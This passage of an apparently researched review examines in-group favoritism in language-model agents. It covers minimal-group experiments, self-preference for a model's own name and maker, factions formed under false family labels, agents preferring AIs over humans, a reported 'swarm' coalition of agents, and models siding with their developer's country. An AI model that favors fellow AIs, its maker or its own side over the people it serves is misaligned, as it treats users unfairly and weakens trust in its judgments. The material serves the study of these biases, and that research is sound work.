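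Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points in the costless task. Their median effect was about 6 points, and it fell to about 2 in the costly task, where the agents could keep points. The history effect was usually larger in the costly task, reaching about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 models. It was small in most costless tests, often because the label had already pushed favoritism close to the maximum. The table shows some of the models.

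| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 1.27 | 5.29 | 7.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
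| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Chen concludes that the large label effect comes mostly from using a task in which the agent gives up nothing by favoring its own group. Every earlier minimal-group study of language models that Chen could find had used such a task. Its wording also seems to encourage favoritism. When Chen deleted only the statement that the agent would receive nothing, the share of decisions that gave all ten points to one candidate fell from more than half to 25%.

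Some of the fall from 6 points to 2 is arithmetic, however, because an agent that keeps more points has fewer left with which to favor anyone. In the worked example, favoritism drops by two-thirds, but Blue's share of the points given away drops only from 80% to 67%. Chen's agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points when they had no history, depending on the model, so this matters a good deal. It also affects the history effect, because nearly all the models kept fewer than 3 points after the ten rounds. If an agent became more generous to everyone but always gave its own group two-thirds of the points it gave away, it would show a larger history effect without becoming more biased.

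Generosity can't explain the strongest results. After ten rounds, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own group nearly all ten points even though it could have kept them. The effect also extended to strangers the agents knew only by group label, and in most models it grew with the number of rounds.

### Copying the group

The live societies can't show why history matters, because the agents produced it themselves. So Chen wrote artificial histories to give the agents in place of the ten rounds. In one, each group favored itself. In another, everyone split their points evenly. In a third, the agent's own group favored the other group. In a fourth, each group favored itself, but the ally in the test had been stingy toward the agent and the rival had been generous.

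The agents then divided points in the costly task. Positive scores favor the agent's own group and negative scores favor the other.

| Model | Groups favor themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favors the other | Stingy ally, generous rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
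| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

On every model, favoritism fell to between 0 and 1.6 points after the even history and reversed when the agent's own group had favored the other group. The reversal is hard to explain as models repeating Tajfel's results, because a model that had learned only that people favor their own group would be unlikely to favor the other.

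In the fourth history, the eleven stronger OpenAI models gave more to the generous rival, while the four smallest still gave more to the stingy ally. Showing the group labels led some mid-sized models to shift back toward favoring their own group.

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 had all split points evenly in the live societies, Astra in 590 of 592 replies. The artificial histories showed that they did so for different reasons. Astra and Sonnet strongly favored their own group once they saw a history of favoritism. They had been fair in the live rounds because they started out fair and then saw everyone else being fair. Astra's favoritism was 5.0 when it saw only other agents' biased choices and 0.2 when it saw only biased choices attributed to itself.

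Opus hardly favored its own group even after seeing both groups do so, yet it copied generosity toward the other group. Chen suggests that Opus has a built-in reluctance to favor its own side. If so, a user could bias Astra or Sonnet by placing it among biased agents, but would find it harder to bias Opus this way.

### Similar peers and correct ones

No answer in Chen's game is factually wrong, though giving points to a stingy ally is unwise. In their experiment with models playing characters, Lei and colleagues also tested whether a model would put similarity ahead of the truth. In some trials, one of the two other characters gave the correct answer. The figures below are for difficult questions from many academic subjects, and for the pairs in which one character was much more similar to the model's own character than the other was.

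| Model | Accuracy when both peers are wrong | When only the dissimilar peer is right | When only the similar peer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

A correct answer from a similar peer raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 34 percentage points, but one from a dissimilar peer raised it by only 5. A dissimilar peer's correct answer did not raise DeepSeek-V3's accuracy. When the two peers were almost equally similar, GPT-4o did about equally well whichever one was right.

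Lei and colleagues call this putting tribe over truth, but their characters differed in more than group membership. In their sample prompt, the model plays a software engineer who values logic. The similar peer is a data scientist who thinks analytically, and the dissimilar peer is an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. A sensible person might trust the data scientist more on a technical question without feeling any group loyalty.

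The effect of difficulty fits this explanation too. Across 57 subjects, GPT-4o tended to favor the similar peer more where its own accuracy was lower (a correlation of −0.70). Lei and colleagues think that hard questions make models rely more on identity, but people also rely more on apparent experts when they don't know the answer. Repeating the test with two equally qualified characters who differed only in hometown or favorite team would help separate the two explanations.

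The preference also shrank when the researchers told GPT-4o to ignore its similarity to the others and judge each answer on its facts. This worked better than making the model argue against both answers or consult imaginary advisers. Because GPT-4o responded so readily to the instruction, it may have been treating similarity as part of its role.

### Does a model have a group?

Chen explains the favoritism by proposing that agents copy the behavior they have observed and use the group label to extend it to strangers, without being attached to any group. The reversals are the best evidence for this explanation. Agents also favored whichever group they currently belonged to. After moving to a new group, agents running on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to a stranger from that group than to a stranger from the old one. For Terra, the difference was 9.8 points.

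Some favoritism survived when Chen hid the group labels, but this may not show a lasting attachment, because the agents still recognized one another's names. When Chen replaced the names as well, the favoritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 models. This check is also useful for interpreting other long simulations. *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) ran agents from six model families for 500 turns and, according to Chen, found that trust within a group was self-reinforcing.

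Copying can explain only part of the favoritism. The label effect of about 2 points appeared in agents that had no history to copy, so it must come from the prompt, training or both. Something also had to start the favoritism in the live societies, where there was no earlier behavior to copy in the first round. The three models with almost no label effect in the costless task (Astra, Sonnet and Opus) never developed favoritism in the live societies. A more complete explanation is that most models start with a weak expectation that groups favor themselves, act on it, and then copy the resulting behavior.

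Chen also found some behavior that resembles loyalty. Agents rarely left their group for a richer one, even when moving was free. Across 2,304 offers, eight of the OpenAI models never accepted and six more accepted at most 10% of the time. The agents usually said they stayed because fellow members had been good to them. But that could be simple reciprocity, and 93% of GPT-4o agents and all GPT-4o mini agents left when the richer group invited them. Several models, including o3, also gave 1 to 4.3 points more to a cheat from their own group than to one from the other. This looks like perpetrator bias, the habit of playing down an ally's wrongdoing, and is harder to explain as copying unless the agents had seen cheats forgiven.

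Another difficulty is that following a group's example may be part of belonging to it. If one group splits its points evenly and the other favors itself, an agent that only copies what it sees should follow whichever behavior is more common in its log, while an agent with something like a group identity should follow its own group. None of Chen's artificial histories had the two groups behave differently in this way.

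The results also depend on the prompt's wording. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, GPT-4.1 mini's history effect in the costly task fell from 3.77 to −0.10, and GPT-4o's fell from 2.45 to 0.58. Nine stronger models kept a history effect above 2 points under all four wordings, so Chen makes the strong claim only for them. Each comparison used only four to eight societies, though each society involved many decisions. The cost was also just points in a prompt, which a model can't spend. An agent that keeps its points may therefore be imitating self-interest, just as an agent in the costless task may be imitating team spirit.

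Hostile camps can form even without favoritism toward a group. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated simple mathematical agents that exchanged opinions, trusted those who agreed with them and learned from those they trusted. The agents split into two camps that distrusted each other and were unrelated to the agents' arbitrary labels, A and B. The camps followed the labels only when the researchers made enough agents more tolerant of messages from agents with their own label and less tolerant of messages from those with the other.

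Caticha and colleagues built that bias into their simulation, so it can't show whether language models have it. They did check the learning rule against a language model, which changed its opinions in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 measurements and its trust in 86.0% of 712. If societies of language models behave in the same way, their dividing into camps wouldn't show that they care about their groups, because each model may only be trusting whoever agrees with it.

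### Could human favoritism work the same way?

The boys in Tajfel's experiments had never seen their assigned groups do anything, so they can't have been copying those groups' behavior. But they had spent years watching members of school teams, gangs and families look after each other. They may have expected the same of the new group, just as a model may carry over an expectation from its training text. This would fit Tajfel's interest in norms, and the finding that stressing equality reduces people's bias in favor of the arbitrary groups they are put in.

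The boys also had nothing to lose, since they couldn't pay themselves. Chen's objection to the costless task therefore applies to the most famous human experiment as well as to the studies of models. In Chen's costless task, the two payments always add up to ten, so an agent that wants the most for its own group makes the same choice as one that wants to beat the other group. Tajfel's payment grids separated those aims, and the desire to beat the other group had more influence on the boys' choices.

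An experimenter could give people Chen's artificial histories. Volunteers would join an arbitrary group, read a record in which its members had favored the other group, and then divide real money, with the option of keeping some. If most volunteers also favored the other group, learned norms would explain much of what psychologists have attributed to group identity. If they favored their own group anyway, people would have a disposition that most of Chen's models lack.

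Even if people behaved exactly like the models, this wouldn't count against Tooby's evolutionary account. A person who joined a new band of foragers would have needed to learn quickly whom its members helped and whom they fought, and natural selection could have favored a readiness to copy them. People would then copy their group because they evolved to live in coalitions, while models would do so because they learned from human writing.

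## Whether models treat other AIs as their own group

People have written endlessly about parties, nations and school teams, and quite a lot about Tajfel's experiments, so a model that favors one of these groups may be repeating what it has read. Groups of AIs are a harder test. For most of the period in which people wrote the training text, there were no real coalitions of AIs to describe. A model that sided with other AIs would therefore be extending a human habit to a new kind of group. (Science fiction is the main exception, because it contains plenty of machines that unite against people.)

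A model may also prefer AIs' work or answers without siding with AIs. Such a preference has at least four possible explanations, and each needs its own experimental control.

| Explanation | Why the model prefers AI output | Control that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | The text resembles what the model would write itself | Hide the authors, then remove the differences in style |
| Self-recognition | The model detects its own work and favors it | Hide the authors, and compare the model's own work with other models' work |
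| Reaction to a label | Words such as "AI assistant" suggest something good, such as accuracy | Keep the work the same and change only the label |
| Siding with a group | The author belongs to the model's own group | Keep the work and the label the same, and change which group the model belongs to |

Reacting to a label is easy to confuse with siding with a group. A researcher can test for the difference by telling the model that it is human. A model that trusts AIs because it has read that they do well in exams should trust them just as much as before, while a model that sides with its own group should start trusting humans more.

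### Familiar style and the model's own text

In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), five models chose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 academic papers and 250 films, and the prompts never revealed who wrote each description. The same five models wrote the descriptions, so each judged its own text as well as the others'. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, did the same task with the descriptions by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The table shows how often people and models chose the model-written description.

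| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

Comparing the models with people helps test whether the model-written descriptions are simply better. If they were, people should prefer them too, and for products they clearly didn't. But only six people judged each kind of item, and the gap between models and people was much smaller for papers and films. The film summaries may also have differed in content, because the models wrote them knowing only the title and year.

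Laurito and colleagues describe the result as potential discrimination against humans as a group. Their experiment can't show whether the models favored the style itself or used it to identify fellow AIs, because the style always differed according to whether the author was a human or an AI. They also suggest that human writing sometimes reveals the author's social class or nationality, and that models may penalize these signs.

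In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) used the data to test for self-recognition. Some models write descriptions that every model likes, and some choose model-written text more often, whichever model wrote it. Żatuchin measured how much more often each model chose its own text than these two effects would predict. For products, models chose their own text 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. Across all three kinds of item, the difference was 1.9 points.

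To find out whether chance could explain this, Żatuchin reassigned which model counted as the "self" for each writer, in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of the 120 arrangements gave a premium at least as large, so the real one is unremarkable. The data would very probably have revealed a premium of 5 points, but they could have missed one of 2 or 3. (Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business.)

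Every model tested chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77% of the time. The simplest explanation is that the models favored a familiar style, since models trained on similar text should write in similar ways.

Other researchers had reported that models favor their own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, in which models that were better at recognizing their own text also favored it more. To remove the effect of style, Chae and colleagues had ten models pick 20 story ingredients, such as events and characters, from a fixed list of 200. Each model did this 30 times. The models then rated the sets from 1 to 7, so they never saw one another's prose. The sets still contained clues to their origin, because a simple classifier identified the model behind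 a set 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Seven of the ten models gave their own sets higher average ratings than the others' sets. But some models made sets that nearly every judge liked, and some judges were stricter than others. After the researchers adjusted for these differences and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar ratings, models rated their own sets only 0.003 points higher. With those two judges included, the figure was 0.18, though an analysis that let the preference vary between judges found no significant effect. So when authorship was hidden and style was removed, models showed little preference for their own sets. This fits a preference for familiar style better than a general habit of favoring one's own work.

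### What a name changes

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges that a set was "your own selection" or came from "another language model," and each label was false half the time. The "own" label raised ratings by 0.43 points relative to the other label, while the true source made a difference of only 0.02. On research proposals, the "own" label raised overall ratings by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility ratings by 0.12.

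The same experiment is evidence against loyalty to AIs in general. Eight of the ten judges rated a set significantly lower when it was labeled as another language model's than when it had no label. If they had treated AIs as their own side, the label should have raised their ratings. Chae and colleagues didn't test a human label, but they cite Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), who found that model judges preferred answers labeled as human to answers labeled as a language model's.

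Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested whether models favor their own names, rather than their own work. They gave a model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of good and bad words, and told it to write one of the names after each word. On the public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favored their own names in 87% to 98% of their answers. But GPT-4o's preference disappeared when the researchers used the API, where it seemed unable to identify itself. When they asked GPT-4o which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0.

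This accident let the researchers assign an identity in one line of the system prompt. The table shows how often GPT-4o's answers favored the name GPT, where 50% means no preference.

| Identity in the prompt | GPT against Gemini | GPT against Claude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 94% | 91% |
| The rival model | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash changed in the same direction, though less completely. The preference also appeared with an invented name, Kingo, so it didn't depend on a real product's reputation. Mentioning a name wasn't enough to create a preference, since "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce one for GPT.

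Even a slight preference could produce these percentages, as with GPT's and Grok's lopsided voting recommendations. The effects were smaller in more realistic tasks. When GPT-4o was assigned the identity of ChatGPT, it rated a job candidate who praised GPT at 5.17 out of 7 and one who praised Gemini at 4.98. When it was assigned the identity of Gemini, it rated them at 5.05 and 5.12. In 20 of 24 comparisons of candidates, security software and medical chatbots, the ratings significantly favored the option that matched the assigned identity.

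Lehr and colleagues argue that the models weren't just playing a role, because telling them to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the preference. That argument is weak, since a model can try to be neutral while still playing a character who thinks highly of ChatGPT. Kozlowski and colleagues similarly found that a one-sentence persona moved liberal or conservative words closer to "good." Models still matched "me" with good words in a version without an assigned name, which is better evidence. But people tend to write favorably about themselves, so a model could have learned this association from their text.

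Whatever the cause, this is a preference for one AI over another. It also extended to the model's maker. GPT-4o favored OpenAI over Google in 98% of its answers when answering as ChatGPT, and in 10% when answering as Gemini. This resembles loyalty to a very small group that excludes most AIs.

### Factions among AIs

A model's name and its way of writing normally go together, so agents that prefer their own kind could be responding to either. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) separated the two by giving agents false names. They put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families, such as Gemma and Qwen, into cooperative games. In Leader Election, at least 75% of the agents had to vote for the same leader within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, agents voted members out until only a few remained. In each round, every agent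 voted and sent a message to two others. The group won or lost together, so no agent gained by favoring its own model family.

The researchers showed the agents their true families, false ones or none. They then looked for clusters of agents that adopted one another's votes and scored how closely the clusters matched the families. A score of about 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect match. These are the scores for groups of 12 with three agents from each family.

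| Labels the agents saw | Families compared with the clusters | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| True | True | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| False | False | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| False | True | 0.04 | 0.03 |

When the labels were false, the clusters matched the names and were almost unrelated to the actual models. Color names such as "teal" and "coral" also split the groups, so the families' reputations can't fully explain the clusters. Style is a poor explanation too, because the clusters changed with the labels, while models were slightly better at predicting messages from their true family regardless of the labels.

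The factions made the groups less effective. On average, labeled groups needed 30% more rounds, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. When the elected leader's answer to a difficult science question became the group's answer, labeled groups were right about a tenth less often.

The same label attracted agents that shared it and not those that didn't, so the agents weren't just reacting to a word in a fixed way. But they may have been using the labels to coordinate. A dozen agents that must agree on a leader, and have little else to tell the candidates apart, could reasonably choose by any visible difference, and then get stuck because each family chooses a different candidate. The rules of Exclusion may have encouraged this. The game ended when the number of agents left equaled the size of the smallest family, so keeping one family and removing everyone else was a natural way to win.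 That might be why the clusters matched the labels better in Exclusion than in Leader Election. The labels divided AIs from one another whether the agents were loyal or only coordinating.

### AIs against humans

Showing that models treat AIs as their own group requires comparing AIs with humans. In one version of their conformity experiment, Soffer and colleagues labeled the seven participants who gave the wrong answer as either AI assistants or humans. In another, they labeled the participants as members of either the model's own family or the GPT family. The table shows how often models switched from a correct answer to the wrong one. Without labels, they switched 13.3% of the time.

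| Groups | Wrong answer from own group | Wrong answer from other group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 points |
| Own family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 points |
| AIs and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 points |

Soffer and colleagues emphasize that the AI label increased conformity the most. But the difference between the two sides was smallest when the sides were AIs and humans, less than half the difference for two meaningless colors. The human label had no statistically significant effect. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training to take human input seriously may keep models from discounting human answers, or that the models already assumed unlabeled participants were human.

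The color labels are better evidence of siding with a group than the AI and human labels. When the researchers swapped the colors, the results hardly changed, so the models were following their own color and not a favorite one. The researchers did not swap the AI and human labels, because they always told the models truthfully that they were AIs. The models may therefore have followed AIs because they expected AIs to be right. Labels that suggest reliability can have an effect of this size. Conformity rose to 19.6% when the participants had a safety credential and the model's own status was unstated.

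Expected accuracy is a weaker explanation for what happened when one of the seven participants answered correctly. If that participant came from the other group, models followed their own group's wrong answer 21.4% of the time on average, up from 16.7% when all seven were wrong. A correct answer should have made models less likely to follow the wrong one, or had no effect. Seeing both labels together may have made the division between the groups more noticeable. This effect, too, was weakest for AIs and humans.

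*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested giving instead of conformity. Sixty-four GPT-4o mini agents divided points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 options. Option 7 treated the recipients equally, and lower numbers favored the agent's own group. In one set of options, option 7 gave both recipients nothing, while option 1 gave 12 points to the agent's own group and took 21 from the other. As in Chen's costless task, the agents couldn't keep any points.

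When the other group also consisted of agents, the average choice in this set was 4.67, a clear bias toward their own group. When the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the average was 6.73, about the same as when both recipients belonged to one group. In another set, the averages were 2.84 when the other group was agents and 6.95 when it was human. The 2.84 is weaker evidence of bias because the extreme options in that set also gave the two recipients more points in total. In the first set, favoritism reduced the total, so a preference for giving out as many points as possible would not explain it.

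Wang and colleagues conclude that agents have a general bias toward their own group, but that a learned norm of treating people fairly suppresses it when they believe a human is involved. In further tests, the bias returned when agents had reason to doubt that the humans were real. The norm is a plausible explanation, but the agents' profiles described them as middle-school students, with names, ages and interests. One agent explained that it had favored "my classmate in Group A." The agents may therefore have been imitating schoolchildren, and the bias is weak evidence of how a model that regards itself as an AI treats other AIs. Taken at face value, the main result is that the agents discriminated against other agents and treated humans fairly, which is the opposite of siding with AIs.

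Some of these results go beyond style and fixed reactions to labels, because the models' behavior depended on which group they belonged to. But the clearest involve colors, false family names and assigned identities, not a shared identity as AIs. Soffer and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing that identity, and it could settle the matter if some of the models were told that they were human. If those models still followed AIs more than people, the reason would be the AIs' reputation, whereas a switch to following people would show that membership was the reason.

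Agents have already formed something like a coalition outside such experiments. Del Giudice and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which about 700 of some 1,200 separately launched agents organized themselves on a shared message board, with roles that nobody had designed. According to Soffer and colleagues, the agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and strongly pressured one another to conform. They shared an identity and acted together, as members of a coalition do, but they may have cooperated simply because it helped with their tasks. The incident also included no comparison that could show whether they would have treated human collaborators differently.

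## Whether partisan dispositions come from pretraining or post-training

Researchers long assumed that a model's political bias came from its pretraining text. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) cites two influential studies as examples. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) found that the slant of the pretraining text predicted a model's behavior on contested topics. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) found that models' survey answers resembled those of groups overrepresented on the web. But *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) cites Santurkar and colleagues as also finding that base models started further to the right and moved left after fine-tuning, so even this early evidence suggested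 that post-training mattered.

Newer studies seem to conflict more openly. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues found that models' policy positions match their training text closely, even before post-training. Bladon and Bent found that base models barely favor any country, and that national favoritism appears only after post-training.

### Political content in the training text

Most companies keep their training text secret, so *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) studied three models with public training data: OLMo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B. The study drew random samples of about 500,000 documents from OLMo 3's main pretraining set and about 200,000 from most of the other datasets, leaving out code, mathematics and text in languages other than English. Two language models labeled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning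 or neutral. The neutral label covered centrist documents and the far more numerous ones with no political content.

| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
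| OLMo 3, fine-tuning examples | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set. The post-training data contained less than half as much political text, but that text was much more one-sided. The true left-to-right ratios may be higher, because the classifier identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones when tested on human-labeled news articles. More documents also came from left-leaning news outlets than from right-leaning ones.

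The imbalance may partly reflect which topics people write about, as well as which side they take. Left-leaning documents often discussed minority rights, renewable energy or affordable housing, while right-leaning ones often discussed markets, Christianity or gun laws. A web with more pages about affordable housing than about gun laws would lean left by this measure.

To find out whether the models held the same positions as their text, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from voting guides in seven European countries. One statement, for example, proposed free childcare on at least three days a week, and agreeing with it counted as support for a larger welfare state. They put each statement to the models in 72 wordings and collected 30 answers to each. From these, they calculated every model's stance on eight policies, from −1 for consistent opposition to +1 for consistent support.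 They scored the documents on the same scale:

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

If 70 documents support a policy and 30 oppose it, for example, the stance is 0.4.

Across the eight policies, the correlation between a model's stances and those in its training data averaged 0.88. For OLMo 3, it was already 0.91 to 0.92 in the base model and rose only to 0.96 after fine-tuning on examples. Ceron and colleagues conclude that pretraining had established the match.

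A correlation of 0.88 is imprecise when it comes from only eight points. Falcon's was also 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98, and Pythia's was 0.66 and not statistically significant. Five of the seven correlations in the average involve versions of OLMo 3, so the average mostly describes that model.

Correlation also doesn't measure how strong the stances are. Suppose the text's stances on three policies are +0.6, +0.2 and −0.4, while a model's are +0.06, +0.02 and −0.04. The correlation is 1, although the model's stances are only a tenth as strong. So even if a base model's stances correlate highly with the text's, post-training could still make the model much more partisan.

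The correlation also can't identify which text a model learned from, because the stances in the four pretraining sets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. If a model correlates at 0.91 with its own data, it must correlate at about 0.76 or more with any set that correlates with that data at 0.96, even one it wasn't trained on. Something else could have shaped both the text and the model's answers. Ceron and colleagues accept that their result doesn't establish a cause.

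The study shows that the models tend to lean the same way as their training text on particular policies, and that OLMo 3 did so before post-training. To show that the text causes this, researchers have to change the text and train the model again, as Hu and colleagues did on a small scale with partisan tweets.

### Base and chat models in international disputes

Bladon and Bent compared seven base models with the chat models their developers made from them. Three came from Western companies (Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 4) and four from Chinese ones (Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Yi 1.5 and GLM 4). All were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

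Bladon and Bent wrote 79 scenarios about clashes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and the other country shoots it down, killing the crew. The first country blames a navigation error, while the second says the incursion was deliberate. Bladon and Bent filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries, then swapped the names so that each country played both parts. They asked models which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. A model that favors a country should name it in answer to the first question and name its opponent in answer to the second. Only 31 scenarios produced this reversal reliably, and the main results come from those.

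Each model answered A or B. Bladon and Bent read the probability of each letter directly and expressed the preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Zero means no preference, and a positive score means the model favors China.

Qwen's base model scored −0.15, which gives odds of e^(−0.15), or 0.86 to 1. That is a 46% chance of siding with China. The chat model scored +2.91, which gives odds of 18.4 to 1, or a 95% chance. Post-training therefore multiplied the odds by e^3.06, or about 21. (Bladon and Bent call this an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 is where the odds ended up.)

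| Chinese model | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

All three Western models moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven models, all but Yi, therefore moved toward what Bladon and Bent count as the developer's side. But only Qwen's chat model clearly favored China, while GLM's and Baichuan's were close to neutral. GLM's base model was unusual in having strong preferences, which post-training reduced. Bladon and Bent suspect that its developer had already trained it on some instructions, and they exclude it from their claim that base models are nearly neutral.

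"The developer's side" here means only for or against China, which is a crude measure of national loyalty. Mistral is French, so its model counts as having moved to the French side because it turned against China. But Bladon and Bent also measured the chat model's attitude to France, and it disfavored France in English (−1.46) and favored it only in French (+0.45). These scores are themselves doubtful, because in English the model put only 9% of its probability on A or B.

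Seven models are also too few to establish a general rule. If each model were equally likely to move either way, there would be a one in eight chance that at least six of the seven would move in the same direction relative to their developers. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives a probability of about 3%, but with so few models, Qwen's very large shift strongly influences that result.

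Qwen's preference for China persisted across three other wordings of the question. Telling it to be as neutral as possible reduced its score on the "more justifiably" question from +3.09 to +1.37. But when it explained its reasoning in a sentence or two before answering, it chose China only about half the time, although its probabilities still slightly favored China (+0.84). A user who asked for an explanation would therefore probably have noticed far less favoritism than the main score suggests.

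### Policy views and national favoritism

A model's policy views and its favoritism toward countries may have different origins. The political text leaned left in all the English-language data that Ceron and colleagues examined. But text about international disputes comes from writers in many countries, whose loyalties may largely cancel out. If so, a base model would lean left on policies such as welfare but favor no country, and the developer would introduce any such favoritism in post-training, deliberately or not.

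The averaging explanation does not fit Qwen well. According to Bladon and Bent, Qwen's developer pretrained it mainly on Chinese text, where one would expect China's side to dominate. If so, the base model should have favored China at least a little.

An experiment with Chinese state media is also evidence that national favoritism does not come from post-training alone. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 13B additional pretraining on news scripted by the Chinese government, followed by standard post-training in English. They then asked the model in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions. After only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers were more favorable to the government than those of the model without the additional pretraining almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

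Waight and colleagues ran the same experiment with other state-controlled news on similar topics and with ordinary Chinese web pages. Both made the answers more favorable, but the scripted news had the strongest effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on additional web pages answered yes, while the model trained on additional scripted articles answered no and referred to "people's democracy." The effect therefore depended on the government's wording as well as the language and subject.

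This is better evidence of a cause than Ceron and colleagues' correlation, because the researchers chose the training text. It shows that pretraining can produce a pro-government slant and that ordinary post-training doesn't necessarily remove it. The experiment differs from normal pretraining, since Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese before and the new articles were added together near the end. But text like state-coordinated news is common in real training data. In a large public collection of Chinese web text, 1.64% of documents closely matched such news, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%, depending on the search term.

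These results don't directly contradict Bladon and Bent's, because praising a government is different from taking its side in a dispute. Their scenarios had to work for any pair of countries, so they excluded Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, the topics on which Chinese state media takes its most distinctive positions. A base model might have learned the official view of Tiananmen without learning to blame Canada for an invented border clash with China.

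Differences between companies' models also suggest that developers have an influence, but don't show whether it comes during pretraining or post-training. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model then judged how favorably its own description portrayed the person. Chinese models answering in Chinese described Chinese, Russian and North Korean leaders more favorably than American models answering in English did, while the American models were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Both the developer's region and the language of the prompt affected the results. *npj Artificial Intelligence* later published the study, according to *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies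 of their creators* (Dolan, 2026).

Buyl and colleagues tested only finished models and didn't try to identify causes. A Chinese company may choose different pretraining text as well as different post-training. The idea that models share their creators' ideology also fits some American companies poorly. Google's model was more favorable to figures associated with progressive causes, and Grok to those associated with national sovereignty, as their companies' political reputations would suggest. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's models unexpectedly resembled Grok more than Google's.

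Pretraining may therefore contribute more to policy views than to national favoritism, but pretraining and post-training can each affect both. Nobody seems to have tested the same models for both at every stage of training, which would be the obvious way to find out.

### What the tests can detect

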